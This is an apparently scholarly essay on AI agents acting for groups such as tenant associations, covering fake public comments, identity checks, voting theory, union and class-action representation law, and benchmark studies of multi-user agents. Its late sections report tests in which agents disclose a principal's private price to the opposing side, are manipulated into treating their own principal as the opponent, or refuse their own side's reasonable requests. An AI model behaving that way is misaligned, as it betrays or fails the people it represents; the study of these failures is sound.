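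Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed SB 1159. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they feared that officials would question people about whether they had used AI, or would dismiss a real person's request as automated. They also argued that agencies could already narrow excessive requests for records. In response, the committee added the protection for people who use AI themselves and the ban on false representation. It also admitted that the bill's effect wasn't entirely clear, since no agency had been treating AI systems as people.

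Ohio has done less. Clean-energy and good-government groups are asking for a crackdown on false comments, and SEJ quotes Catherine Turcer of Common Cause Ohio, who warns that nothing will improve without action. The state's energy board could begin by calling a random sample of commenters before each hearing, so that their answers can still affect the decision.

In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, made nonbinding recommendations on mass and fake comments. It suggested software that groups identical comments, tests that separate people from bots when they submit, and a way for people to have comments falsely filed in their names removed or made anonymous. The last idea is still useful. The bot tests are less useful now because, as Adler and colleagues point out, such tests don't reliably stop capable AI.

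New York's settlements with the contractors behind the fake net neutrality comments also required them to change how they run future campaigns. But the first settlements came four years after the comments, too late to affect the decision, and the sponsors paid nothing. Penalties would deter sponsors more if sponsors were held responsible for their contractors' fraud whenever they had ignored clear warnings.

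AI companies can enforce their own usage rules faster than a court can act. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's rules of September 2025 were narrower and prohibited deceptive political uses and the targeting of voters. Read literally, a ban on lobbying could stop honest tenants from using an agent to help them write to their council. The narrower rules would allow this, but the company would have to recognize deception, and a request for 3,000 letters looks much the same whether or not 3,000 tenants have agreed to them. A determined sponsor can also download an open model and run it where no AI company can see the requests.

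### The case for anonymity

Every check that identifies people can also expose them. The Supreme Court protected the NAACP's membership lists in 1958 for this reason, and in 1995 it extended similar protection to a lone pamphleteer, Margaret McIntyre. Ohio had fined her $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, the Court struck down the law behind the fine and called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent".

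McIntyre's signature also made one woman sound like a group, and astroturf does much the same on a larger scale. Readers of her leaflet could judge its argument without knowing how many parents agreed with it. A council that counts 3,000 letters is relying on the number, so it has a stronger reason to check whether the 3,000 senders are real people.

The Court has treated signatures differently from leaflets. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), it ruled that Washington State could generally release the names of people who sign referendum petitions, partly because this helps expose fraud, but it allowed for exceptions where signers would probably face threats or harassment. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the state. These cases suggest that a disclosure rule is more likely to survive a legal challenge if it has a narrow purpose and requires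 only the information that purpose needs.

The council needs to know that the senders are real, but it rarely needs to publish their names. An auditor can confirm that they are real without telling the landlord who they are. Oakland Privacy notes that California's open-meeting law for local governments lets people comment anonymously or under an alias. A council can still listen to an anonymous tenant's argument about the rent cap, but it shouldn't count her letter as evidence of how many people agree.

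Even optional checks put pressure on people. If 2,500 of the 3,000 letters carry a credential, the council may assume that the other 500 are fake. Some could come from tenants with no papers, no smartphone or the most to fear from their landlord. Adler and colleagues recognize this danger for people who choose not to verify themselves. Sampling puts pressure on fewer people, 60 instead of 3,000. For most local decisions, a city should probably start with sampling and use credentials only when a sample finds many fakes or each person's response has to count exactly once.

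### What an honest organizing agent should record and disclose

An agent can make all of these checks easier by keeping good records from the start. For each member, it should keep a private record of:

- how it found her, and how someone confirmed that she is a real tenant
- what it told her about the proposal, including the main argument against her side
- what she said in her own words, before it suggested anything
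- the exact text she approved, when she approved it and when her permission expires
- any payment, prize or other benefit that anyone offered her
- any other agent or contractor that handled her letter
- whether she later changed her mind or withdrew

With the letters, the agent should tell the council:

- which organization runs the campaign, who directs it and who provides a large share of its money
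- that AI helped write the letters, and how
- how many people it contacted, and how many agreed, disagreed or didn't answer
- whether it offered the same help to people who disagreed
- how an independent auditor can reach a random sample of the senders, who have agreed to this in advance
- how many letters it has corrected or withdrawn since sending them

A one-sided campaign would least like to reveal the third item. A council that reads "We asked 10,000 tenants; 3,000 supported the cap, 400 opposed it and 6,600 did not answer" learns much more than it would from 3,000 letters alone. The fourth item shows whether the 400 opponents had a fair chance to be heard.

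The association should keep the landlord from seeing the private record, store no copies of identity papers, and delete the record once the council has decided and the time for challenging the decision has passed. Until then, every tenant should be able to see and correct her own entry.

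## Learning and combining what members want

A verified list of 3,000 tenants establishes whom an agent represents, but the agent still has to find out what they want and combine their different wishes into one demand. Many tenants won't answer its questions, so whoever runs the agent may be tempted to let it guess their answers.

### What an agent gets wrong when it guesses

Spangher and colleagues tested this kind of guessing with DOCKETBench, a benchmark they built from their collection of public comments on American federal rules. It covers 558 rulemakings and more than 43,000 distinct points from those comments. They showed five AI models the text of proposed rules, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with the real comments. Only 18–30% of the models' points matched one that a commenter had made.

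An agent misrepresents its members when it presents a point none of them raised as their view, even if the point is a good one. This can affect policy, since agencies sometimes copy commenters' wording into their rules.

The models also argued differently from people. About 60% of GPT-5-mini's points were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's, and fewer than 1% drew on personal experience, compared with 6%. Only 5% opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's points. An agent like this, asked to comment on a new lease, might suggest a longer notice period for inspections when the tenants want to reject the whole lease because the last inspector walked in on one of them.

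When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, the researchers checked whether they took the same side. Four of the five models agreed least with labor unions, at rates from 26% for Llama-3.3-70B to 61% for GPT-5. Real commenters agreed with each other about 75% of the time. They also tended to disagree with unions, but less than the models did. Spangher and colleagues think this is because the models default to the procedural and economic arguments that government and industry use. Three-quarters of the unions' points were about safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

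Telling a model to write as a union, or as one of six other kinds of commenter, barely helped. The share of its points that matched points in real comments changed by about two percentage points at most. The models covered more of what people had said, but mostly because they wrote several times as many points. GPT-5 gained more from facts that the researchers had taken from comments on other rules, which raised its share of matching points from 18% to 25%. The models seem to have lacked information about what each group wanted, and telling them to speak for the group can't supply it.

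GPT-5, the newest of the five models tested, had the lowest share of matching points, so a more capable model isn't automatically better at guessing. Today's models may do better, but no model can identify an elevator that has been stuck since March unless somebody reports it. This is another reason for an agent to ask workers or tenants before it speaks for them, especially about dangers they see every day that rarely appear in official documents.

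### Predicting views from members' own words

An agent can't ask every member about every draft, so it may have to predict some of their responses. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what particular people would say. They used data from discussions in which three to five people in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. An AI mediator drafted a group statement, each person criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticism in each person's place, based on the opinion that person had already given.

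They argue that a good representative doesn't need to reproduce someone's words, as long as the group reaches an outcome that is just as good for her. The trained models did well by this standard, since the final statements lost little or no support even when the models replaced everyone's criticism with their own. But another AI model estimated that support, and nobody asked the participants.

The standard can also pass a bad representative. One participant accepted the idea of a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model repeated the warning, while the smaller one wrote only that it agreed with the draft. If the mediator ignores the warning anyway, both models lead to the same outcome and both pass. The researchers noticed that their mediator tended to disregard unusual criticism. So if only one tenant in a building needs a wheelchair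 ramp, a representative that never mentions it could pass this test if the mediator would have ignored her need anyway. Jarrett and colleagues built their models for simulations and don't recommend them as substitutes for people who can be held accountable for a decision.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) combined prediction with voting theory in *Generative Social Choice*. They asked 100 Americans to explain their views on abortion, which typically took 26 minutes, and to rate five sample statements. GPT-4o then predicted how each person would rate a statement from their answers and other ratings. When two actual ratings differed, the predictions ranked them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

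The system next wrote five statements, each meant to represent a fifth of the public, and the researchers tested them on 100 new people. They matched 20 people to each statement so that the ratings would be as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o read all the original answers and wrote five statements in one attempt, the figure was 78. Most of the success therefore seems to have come from people's own detailed answers.

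The more elaborate procedure does offer a guarantee, called balanced justified representation. With 10,000 tenants and five statements, any 2,000 who share a view are entitled to one of the five. If all 2,000 would rate some statement at 5 or higher, at least one of them must be assigned a statement she rates at 5 or higher.

This guarantee assumes perfect predictions. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, proved a version that weakens gradually as the predictions get worse. They also made the space for each view proportional to the number of people who hold it. If nine tenants want to stay and one wants to leave, the nine get about nine-tenths of the words, because a summary with one sentence for each side would be misleading.

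Fish and colleagues still want people to have the final say when the stakes are high. Participants would vote on both the AI's statements and ones they had written, and would reject the AI's list if the votes showed that it had overlooked a large enough group. A tenant association could use such a list to see how its members are divided. But the tenants can't sign five settlements, so someone has to combine their views into one decision.

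### Two settlements and four rules

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the problem of an agent with several principals as a sum. The agent should choose the permitted action *a* that maximizes

*w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)*,

where *Uᵢ(a)* is how good the action is for member *i*, and the weight *wᵢ* is how much that member counts. The limits on what is permitted might include a ban on revealing one member's private information to another.

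Yang and colleagues describe the weights in the formula as "externally specified", and they test models only where the priorities are already fixed. In a company, the weights can follow rank, so that a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's. A tenant association has no such ranking. Even with equal weights, the tenants would have to decide whether to count people or households, and whether someone owed $2,000 should count for more than someone owed $200.

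Even with equal weights, adding up the benefits is only one of several reasonable rules. Suppose a landlord offers 100 tenants two settlements. Under settlement X, 60 tenants get 10 units of benefit each and the other 40 get nothing. Under settlement Y, the same 60 get 6 each and the other 40 get 5 each. If there is no deal, everyone gets nothing.

| Rule | Settlement X | Settlement Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
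| **Majority vote** | 60 votes | 40 votes | X |
| **Total benefit** | 600 | 560 | X |
| **Help the worst off** | Lowest benefit is 0 | Lowest benefit is 5 | Y |
| **Nash product** | 0 | 6⁶⁰ × 5⁴⁰ | Y |

The Nash product multiplies together each person's gain compared with no deal. If any one person gains nothing, the product is zero. If X instead gave the 40 tenants 3 units each, X would have the higher Nash product, but Y would still be the choice under the rule of helping the worst off.

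Small changes in the weights can also change the result. Under the total-benefit rule, Y wins if each of the 40 counts for just over 1.2 times as much as each of the 60. An agent could give the 40 that extra weight because they are poorer, or refuse to because everyone should count the same. An agent that announces "the best settlement" has already chosen the weights for the tenants.

Sometimes the group can avoid the choice. If the units are money, the tenants could accept X, and each of the 60 could give up 3.5 units, enough to pay each of the 40 tenants 5.25. The 60 would keep 6.5 each, so everyone would do better than under Y. But the 40 would need a binding promise of payment before the vote, and the tenants couldn't divide a benefit like a repaired elevator in one building.

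### Why no voting rule does everything

A majority vote always gives a clear answer between two options, apart from ties. With three options it may not. Suppose 90 tenants have to choose between demanding repairs, lower rent or a buyout, in which the landlord pays them to move out. They fall into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30 tenants** | Repairs | Lower rent | Buyout |
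| **30 tenants** | Lower rent | Buyout | Repairs |
| **30 tenants** | Buyout | Repairs | Lower rent |

Repairs beat lower rent, lower rent beats a buyout, and a buyout beats repairs, each by 60 votes to 30. The majority's preferences go in a circle, so whatever the group demands, the landlord can offer something that two-thirds of the tenants prefer.

The agent that schedules the votes could also decide the outcome without miscounting any of them. If the tenants first choose between repairs and lower rent, and then between the winner and a buyout, they get the buyout. If they first choose between lower rent and a buyout, and then between the winner and repairs, they get repairs.

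The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this isn't just a flaw of majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains his result, which concerns any method of turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No method can meet all of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, with no circles.
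- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The last condition is the most controversial, but giving it up can let someone change the winner by adding an option that loses. Suppose five tenants rank their options, and each option gets a point for every option ranked below it. Three tenants prefer repairs to lower rent and two prefer the reverse, so repairs win by 3 points to 2. The landlord then adds a buyout. The first three tenants rank it last, and the other two rank it between lower rent and repairs. Lower rent now wins with 7 points to 6 for repairs and 2 for the buyout, although nobody changed their mind about repairs or rent.

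Some scholars think Arrow's theorem shows that the will of the people doesn't exist. Others think his conditions are too strict. For example, a group doesn't always need a method that works for every possible set of rankings. If the tenants disagree only about how large a refund to demand, and each prefers demands closer to her own ideal, majority votes can't produce a cycle.

Another way out is to ask how strongly people feel, which rankings leave out. An agent could easily have 10,000 tenants score each option from 0 to 10. Arrow considered this, but wrote that it "seems to make no sense to add" one person's utility to another's. He saw no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite one. Two tenants may both give repairs an 8, though one is mildly annoyed by a dripping tap and the other can't sleep because of the mold. An agent that talks with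 both could learn about the tap and the mold, but it would still have to judge how much each should count.

### When members have a reason to exaggerate

Scores also give people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the agent uses the total-benefit rule to choose between X and Y. If the 40 tenants say Y is worth 7 units to each of them instead of 5, its total rises to 640 and it beats X. The other 60 could respond by saying Y is worth nothing to them. The agent would then be adding up scores that don't reflect either group's real interests.

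A majority vote between two options doesn't have this problem, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With three or more possible outcomes, any rule that doesn't use chance or let one person dictate the result will sometimes let somebody do better by misreporting what she wants. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s, as *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) recounts.

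Gibbard later extended the result to rules that use chance. According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014), a rule that never rewards lying, and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, must work like a lottery that picks one voter to decide the outcome. The tenants could draw a name and accept that person's favorite settlement. No one would gain by lying, but few would want a stranger to decide about their home.

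People can also mislead an agent that learns what they want by watching what they do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act, infers what each wants, and tries to maximize their total benefit. Gibbard's result applies here too. In a simulation, one person could pull the robot toward her own goal by acting as though she cared about something more than she did. A computer could quickly work out the most effective way to do this, so if every tenant had her own AI agent, those agents could do the calculation for all of them.

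Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning people's preferences from choices that affect them directly, so that misreporting has a downside for them. They calculated the effect for a vote among three people with three options. When votes had no other consequences, a third of the possible preferences gave a voter a reason to misreport. When each voter's choice also affected her directly, and she cared as much about that as about the group's decision, the share fell to a ninth.

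A tenant association could apply this by paying for one repair in each apartment and letting the tenant choose it. The agent would then use these choices to decide which repairs to demand for all apartments. A tenant who pretended to care most about new windows would get windows and keep her broken heater. The choices could still mislead the agent, because a tenant might choose to fix an urgent leak even though she cares more about the heating in the long run. Asking tenants to spend their own money would be worse, because richer tenants would seem to care more.

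### When majorities contradict themselves

A group may also have to agree on reasons, for instance when it explains a demand to a court. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay raise to buy a guard against electric shocks. They will give up the raise only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

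| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employee 1** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Employee 2** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Employee 3** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each reason for giving up the raise, but all three employees refuse to give it up. The group's views are therefore inconsistent, even though each employee's own views are consistent.

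An AI agent could easily make this mistake. Suppose it asks tenants in separate surveys whether the overcharge is serious, whether a rent strike would work and whether they could bear the risk. If a majority says yes to each question, the agent may conclude that the tenants want a strike, even if every one of them opposes it. If it asks only about the strike, it avoids this mistake, but the group may be unable to give a consistent explanation for its decision.

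List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgments if it accepts any combination of consistent individual views, counts everyone equally and treats every question in the same way. Groups can avoid the problem by giving up one of these three conditions. Members can talk until their views are similar enough to avoid contradictions, though discussion doesn't always bring their views closer. They can give one person the authority to resolve contradictions. Or they can settle certain questions first and let the answers determine the rest, but then they have to agree on which questions come first. In the employees' case, that choice alone decides whether they get the guard or the raise.

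### Choosing the rule

A more intelligent agent would face the same difficulties. The theorems apply to any procedure, and in the choice between X and Y the agent already knows what everyone would get. The tenants still disagree about what is fair, and the agent can't find a neutral answer by calculation. The tenants have to choose the rule, but the agent can help by showing them what each rule would do in a few realistic cases, including cases where they would lose.

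The tenants are more likely to choose a rule fairly before the landlord makes an offer, because a tenant who doesn't know whether she would be one of the 60 or one of the 40 has less reason to push for a rule that favors her side. They will also need a way to make this first decision, and they can't justify a rule by using that same rule to choose it. A two-thirds vote would be a sensible start, because the rule will bind people in later disputes.

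Their choice of rule has practical limits. A rule can use only what the agent can find out, so one that depends on honest scores won't work well if people have much to gain by exaggerating. The losers also have to be able to check the result. Most people can check a vote count, but few could check a product of 10,000 numbers.

The majority also needs the minority. If the 60 tenants insist on X, the other 40 may quit the association, and the landlord will then face 60 organized tenants instead of 100. So even a selfish majority has a reason to accept some protection for everyone else. For example, the tenants could agree to decide by majority vote, but only among settlements that give every member at least 3 units, which would rule out X. In the formula from Yang and colleagues, such a minimum is a limit on what the agent may do, so it holds whatever the weights are. It would guarantee outvoted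 members something, though it wouldn't settle everything the group owes them.

If there may be more than two options, the tenants should also decide in advance what to do if the votes go in a circle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Once that happens, each group will know which rule favors it. The tenants could pick the option whose worst defeat was the narrowest, or keep their current demand until enough people change their minds.

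## What an agent owes members who disagree

Suppose 3,000 tenants are withholding their rent until their landlord refunds the $200 he overcharged each of them. Of these, 1,800 live in his newer buildings and 1,200 in older ones. On Wednesday he writes to the AI agent that represents them all, offering a full refund to everyone in the newer buildings who pays the rent by Friday and nothing to anyone else. He asks the agent to recommend the offer to the 1,800 and not to mention it to the 1,200.

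If the tenants decide by simple majority, the 1,800 can vote to accept the offer and end the strike. Even then, the agent would not know what it still owed the members who lost the vote.

Unions, courts and lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades, but their rules bind people and organizations, so they don't apply directly to software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the usual legal definition of agency, in which one person agrees to act for another under that person's control. A tenant who felt betrayed would probably have to sue the association or company that ran the agent. Kolt also warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways to keep human agents honest, might not work for software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. The tenants therefore have good reason to settle the agent's duties before it starts bargaining.

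### A union's duty to the minority

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad Co.* (1944) concerned a union that bargained against Bester Steele, a Black locomotive fireman it represented. Federal law let the majority of the railroad's firemen choose one union to bargain for all of them. Most were white, and the union they chose did not admit Black members. According to Steele's complaint, in 1940 the union asked 21 railroads, without telling the Black firemen, to change their contracts so that they would eventually employ only white firemen. An agreement the next year limited Black firemen to half of the jobs in each class of service and gave white men every vacancy until the railroads reached that limit. Steele lost a good job on passenger trains, spent 16 days out of work and came back to harder work for less pay.

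The Court ruled that a union with the sole right to bargain for a group must act "for and not against" everyone in it, including people it won't admit as members. The union must consider their views, tell them what it plans to do and give them a hearing where fairness requires it. It can still agree to terms that suit some workers better than others, but only if those terms are based on relevant differences such as seniority, skill or type of work.

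By this test, the age of a tenant's building matters only if it affects what the landlord owes her. If he had overcharged tenants in the newer buildings more, the agent could accept larger refunds for them. Here everyone lost the same $200, so an agent that represents both groups shouldn't negotiate refunds for only one.

The Court relied on the fact that the Black firemen could not choose another union or bargain for themselves. Tenants can usually leave an association, which weakens the case for a strict duty. But leaving does little good if the landlord talks only to the association's agent, so the agent's duty should be stricter when members have fewer alternatives.

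After the ruling, the union owed Steele fairness but could still refuse him membership, and therefore a vote. Workers also had to enforce the duty of fairness one lawsuit at a time. Eight years later, in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Howard*, the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with another railroad union that had forced through a contract hostile to Black workers. Besides a promise of fair treatment, the 1,200 tenants need votes and a way to replace the people who run the agent.

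A Kansas City meatpacking plant dismissed Benjamin Owens because of his high blood pressure. His union took his complaint through four of the five steps in its contract and paid for a new medical examination. When the result went against him, the union refused to go to arbitration, the last step. A jury awarded him damages from the union, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award in *Vaca v. Sipes* (1967). The Court held that a union breaks its duty to a member only if its conduct is "arbitrary, discriminatory, or in bad faith". A union can't ignore a good complaint or handle it carelessly, but it doesn't have to take every good complaint to arbitration.

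One reason was cost. The company's plants had produced 967 complaints in about two years, and only one had gone to arbitration. If every worker could insist on arbitration, the system might collapse. An AI agent weakens this argument because it can prepare another case at very little cost. But the Court also wanted unions to treat similar complaints alike and employers to trust that a settlement would hold. A landlord will also want to trust that a settlement with the tenants will hold.

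In 1991 Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, applied the same test to a union's agreement to end a strike. A union may make a bad deal without breaking its duty, as long as the deal wasn't irrational given what the union knew at the time. This makes the test much more useful for identifying betrayal than poor work. An agent could satisfy it and still win almost nothing for the 1,200, provided it had honestly tried.

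### When one representative isn't enough

Sometimes members' interests differ so much that one representative can't serve them all, even with honest effort. In *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a class action meant to settle the future claims of everyone 20 companies had exposed to asbestos. The class could have included millions of people. Some were already ill and wanted generous payments at once. Others had no symptoms but might fall ill decades later, so they needed a fund that would last and keep up with inflation. The same nine lead plaintiffs represented both groups, and the settlement made no adjustment for inflation.

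The trial judge had refused to divide the class into subclasses, partly because doing so would add cost and confusion. He also reasoned that everyone wanted the largest possible payments. The Supreme Court replied that the settlement also decided who would get what, and that nobody had bargained for either group alone. The agreement therefore had "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" for people with such different needs.

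The way the lawyers reached the deal closely resembles the landlord's offer. They already had thousands of clients with pending lawsuits, and the companies said they would resist settling those cases without some protection against future claims. Once a deal on future claims looked likely, the companies settled the existing clients' cases separately, in one instance for more than $200 million. Objectors to the class settlement said it paid much less than the existing clients had received. A lawyer in that position can help one group by making concessions on behalf of another, perhaps without noticing.

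Class members had only three months in which they could leave the class. Casimir Balonis, who had worked with asbestos in the 1940s, learned in May 1994, after that period had ended, that he had a deadly cancer. He and his wife sued anyway and faced a contempt charge. He died in 1996. The right to leave does little to help people who can't yet know they need it. A settlement this summer shouldn't make some tenants give up claims over broken heating that they will only discover next winter.

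Subclasses would cost much less with AI, because a second agent is cheap to run. But two agents aren't independent if they share a memory or take instructions from the same committee, so each group would need its own agent, records and leaders. AI also can't stop division from weakening a group, and one that divides over every disagreement will soon have no bargaining power. *Amchem* left many asbestos victims without a settlement. The Court accepted that a national compensation system might serve them best, but Congress hadn't created one.

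Lawyers who represent several clients individually face a stricter rule. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.8(g), which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may not settle their claims together unless each client agrees in writing. The lawyer must first tell each client what claims the deal covers and what everyone else will get or give up. This makes it very difficult to secretly make a deal for the largest group. But with thousands of clients, it can let a few people block a deal that nearly everyone wants.

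Clients might try to avoid that by agreeing in advance to accept a majority's decision. In a 2006 case involving 154 clients of one lawyer, New Jersey's highest court ruled that the state's version of the rule did not allow such agreements. The American Law Institute, which drafts proposals for legal reform, later suggested letting clients bind themselves in advance to the decision of a substantial majority, with safeguards. Both positions are reasonable, because an advance agreement prevents blackmail by holdouts, but people who sign one can't know what they will later have to give up.

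### Representatives with goals of their own

A representative can also fail people by pursuing an ideal. Bell (1976) wrote about this from experience in *Serving Two Masters*. In the 1960s he worked for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, which was suing to enforce *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated public schools. In 1961 a group of Black parents from Leake County, Mississippi, asked him to help reopen their children's school, which the community had helped maintain since the 1930s and also used as a meeting place. Bell told them that his organization no longer tried to improve separate schools, but could probably help if they wanted to desegregate the whole school system. They agreed, and the suit began in 1963.

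Bell gave the parents what he then thought was the best legal advice, but nobody made the case for what they had come to ask for. He later noted that the parents, who had almost nowhere else to turn, "had not been exposed to an adversary discussion".

The disagreement was more open in Boston. In 1975 almost two dozen Black community leaders told the judge in the city's desegregation case that their children's learning mattered most. The plaintiffs' lawyers were sympathetic but argued that the law put desegregation first, and their plan reflected few of the leaders' concerns. Bell thought civil rights lawyers were serving both their clients and the donors who funded the lawsuits out of a belief in integration. The New Republic's *For Whom the Bell Tolls* quotes him urging the lawyers to give up their "single-minded commitment to racial balance".

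Nathaniel Jones, the NAACP's general counsel, made a serious case for the lawyers. He called state-imposed segregation "a living insult" and said that *Brown* was about human rights, whatever its effect on test scores. A lawyer who settled for better segregated schools might have helped one group of parents while weakening everyone else's right not to be segregated. Bell also accepted that lawyers and parents had wanted the same thing in the early years. Their aims diverged later, as white families left city schools and lawsuits outlasted the children's time in school.

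The tenants' consent can go out of date. An agent whose members voted in March to demand refunds should ask them again in September if the strike is still going. It should also show them more than one course of action before they choose, because other people's preferences could shape its advice without anyone intending to mislead the tenants. Its maker may have trained it to prefer compromise, for example, and a foundation that pays for it may want a test case.

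Political theorists have long argued about how far a representative should follow instructions. A delegate does what the people he represents tell him to do, while a trustee does what he judges best for them. Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that neither idea is enough, because a representative has to do more than pass on orders but can't regularly ignore what people want. In her account, a representative acts in people's interests and responds to their wishes, and owes them a good explanation when the two conflict.

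An AI agent can act as a delegate more easily than a person can, because it can ask 3,000 people a question in a minute. The tenants could still leave wording and timing to the agent and keep the major decisions for themselves. If the agent thinks they are making a mistake, it should tell them why and then follow their decision, unless doing so would mean deceiving or betraying some of them.

The people who run the agent can also gradually stop representing the members. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels argued that large organizations always end up ruled by a few leaders, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. He studied European socialist parties, mainly the German Social Democrats, because their commitment to democracy should have made them the hardest test of his theory. In his account, a large party needs full-time officials, who learn skills that ordinary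 members lack and control the party's newspapers and funds. Most members are too busy or grateful to challenge the officials, who come to value their own positions.

The best-known reply is *Union Democracy* (1956), in which Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union. Two parties competed for control, and leaders regularly lost elections. The conditions were unusual, since printers often spent their free time together and had strong local branches, so the book shows that oligarchy can be avoided, but not that avoiding it is easy. Later, the sociologists Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman described local unions in California that had been cautious for years and then became more radical, often when a crisis brought in new leaders from other movements.

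An AI agent could weaken one cause of oligarchy by giving ordinary members much of the expert help that only officials used to have. But it could strengthen another, because whoever writes its instructions influences what every member hears. To counter that influence, as the printers' example suggests, any 100 members should be able to have the agent send their case to everyone, unedited, even if the committee in charge objects.

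### How current agents manage

Yang and colleagues tested 26 AI models on Muses-Bench, a set of simulated office tasks in which one model serves several people. In the first task, when people's instructions conflicted, the model had to follow the person with more authority. For example, a chief executive might stop a project that an engineer wanted to continue. Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out its instructions correctly 86% of the time when they were compatible and 62% when they conflicted. The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94% to 87%.

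In the second task, the models guarded confidential information, such as salaries, from people who pretended to have permission or applied pressure. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% on privacy but only 60.4% on helping people who were entitled to the information. An agent like that might keep a tenant's confidential information from her landlord but also refuse to tell the tenant about her own claim.

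The third task was to arrange a meeting among several people, played by other AI models, whose calendars differed. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a valid time in 80% of cases. When the researchers gave four older models the same calendars but let one organizer speak for everyone, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, so much of the difficulty lay in keeping track of several people. Larger groups were harder. Using a weaker model to play the people lowered success by 3 to 28 points, so the 80% is a poor guide to how an agent would do with real tenants.

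Muses-Bench tests obedience to a fixed ranking, not fairness, so a model that always sided with the chief executive could get full marks even if the engineer was right. Yang and colleagues say they don't recommend such rankings for real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 7 points lower when junior employees had the most authority, although its instructions said job titles didn't decide who was in charge. A tenants' agent might similarly defer to the member who writes like a lawyer.

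The landlord will also put pressure on the agent. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models, each acting for one person while talking to someone with opposing interests. In one example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000, and the owner has privately said she would accept $12,000. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent tells him. An agent could also fail by giving in to an ultimatum, hinting that the owner is in a hurry, or refusing the owner's reasonable requests.

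Nine of the models failed in at most about 20% of trials, and one failed in 46%. The other three failed in 54–75%, almost always because they refused their own side's requests. Instructions to treat the other party as an untrustworthy stranger helped some models but made the most cautious ones refuse more often. Neither instructions nor further training produced a model that reliably resisted the other party and rarely refused its own side. The opponents were AI models, and Li and Shi expect human opponents to be harder to resist. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents for such disputes.

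In 12 trials designed to make an agent treat its own principal as the opponent, the agent did so in nine. When the researchers labeled each message with its sender, the number fell to three. Labels will be harder for a group's agent to assign, because a tenant who has privately accepted the landlord's money is still a member until she leaves. The agent shouldn't give any individual member information that would badly hurt the group if the landlord saw it, such as how many strikers are close to giving up.

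AI companies' own rules leave much of this to whoever sets up the agent. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets the business using Claude give different users authority over different matters, such as a project's design and its budget. It also tells Claude to be honest and considerate toward the other side in a negotiation without representing that side's interests. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's instructions above developers', and developers' above users'. When two instructions have the same rank, the later one generally takes priority, which in a group chat could let whichever tenant wrote last overrule the others. Neither document explains how to be fair to equals who want different things, so the tenants would have to write those rules themselves.

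### Answering the landlord's offer

The legal rules and the tests suggest a procedure, most of which the tenants should agree on before the strike begins:

1. State the mandate. The agent may negotiate over refunds and repairs, but only the members can accept a deal. The mandate expires after six months unless they renew it. The landlord gets a copy, so he knows that the agent can't keep an offer secret from the members.
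2. Disclose the conflict. On Wednesday, the agent sends the full offer to all 3,000 tenants at the same time. It tells them that their interests now differ and that it can't advise one group against the other.
3. Keep confidences. Suppose 300 tenants have told the agent that they urgently need money. It doesn't tell the landlord or their neighbors, and it doesn't use what they said to press them to accept or refuse.
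4. Seek consent. A majority can end the joint strike, but it can't give up anyone else's claim to a refund. Each tenant has to agree to that herself, after seeing what the others would get.
5. Split the group or withdraw. If the 1,800 want to negotiate separately, the agent stops bargaining for both groups. Each group chooses people to run a new agent, which starts with only the information that its own members decide to share.
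6. Allow exit. Any tenant can take the refund and leave with a copy of her own records. The agent tells the remaining strikers how many have left, but not who.
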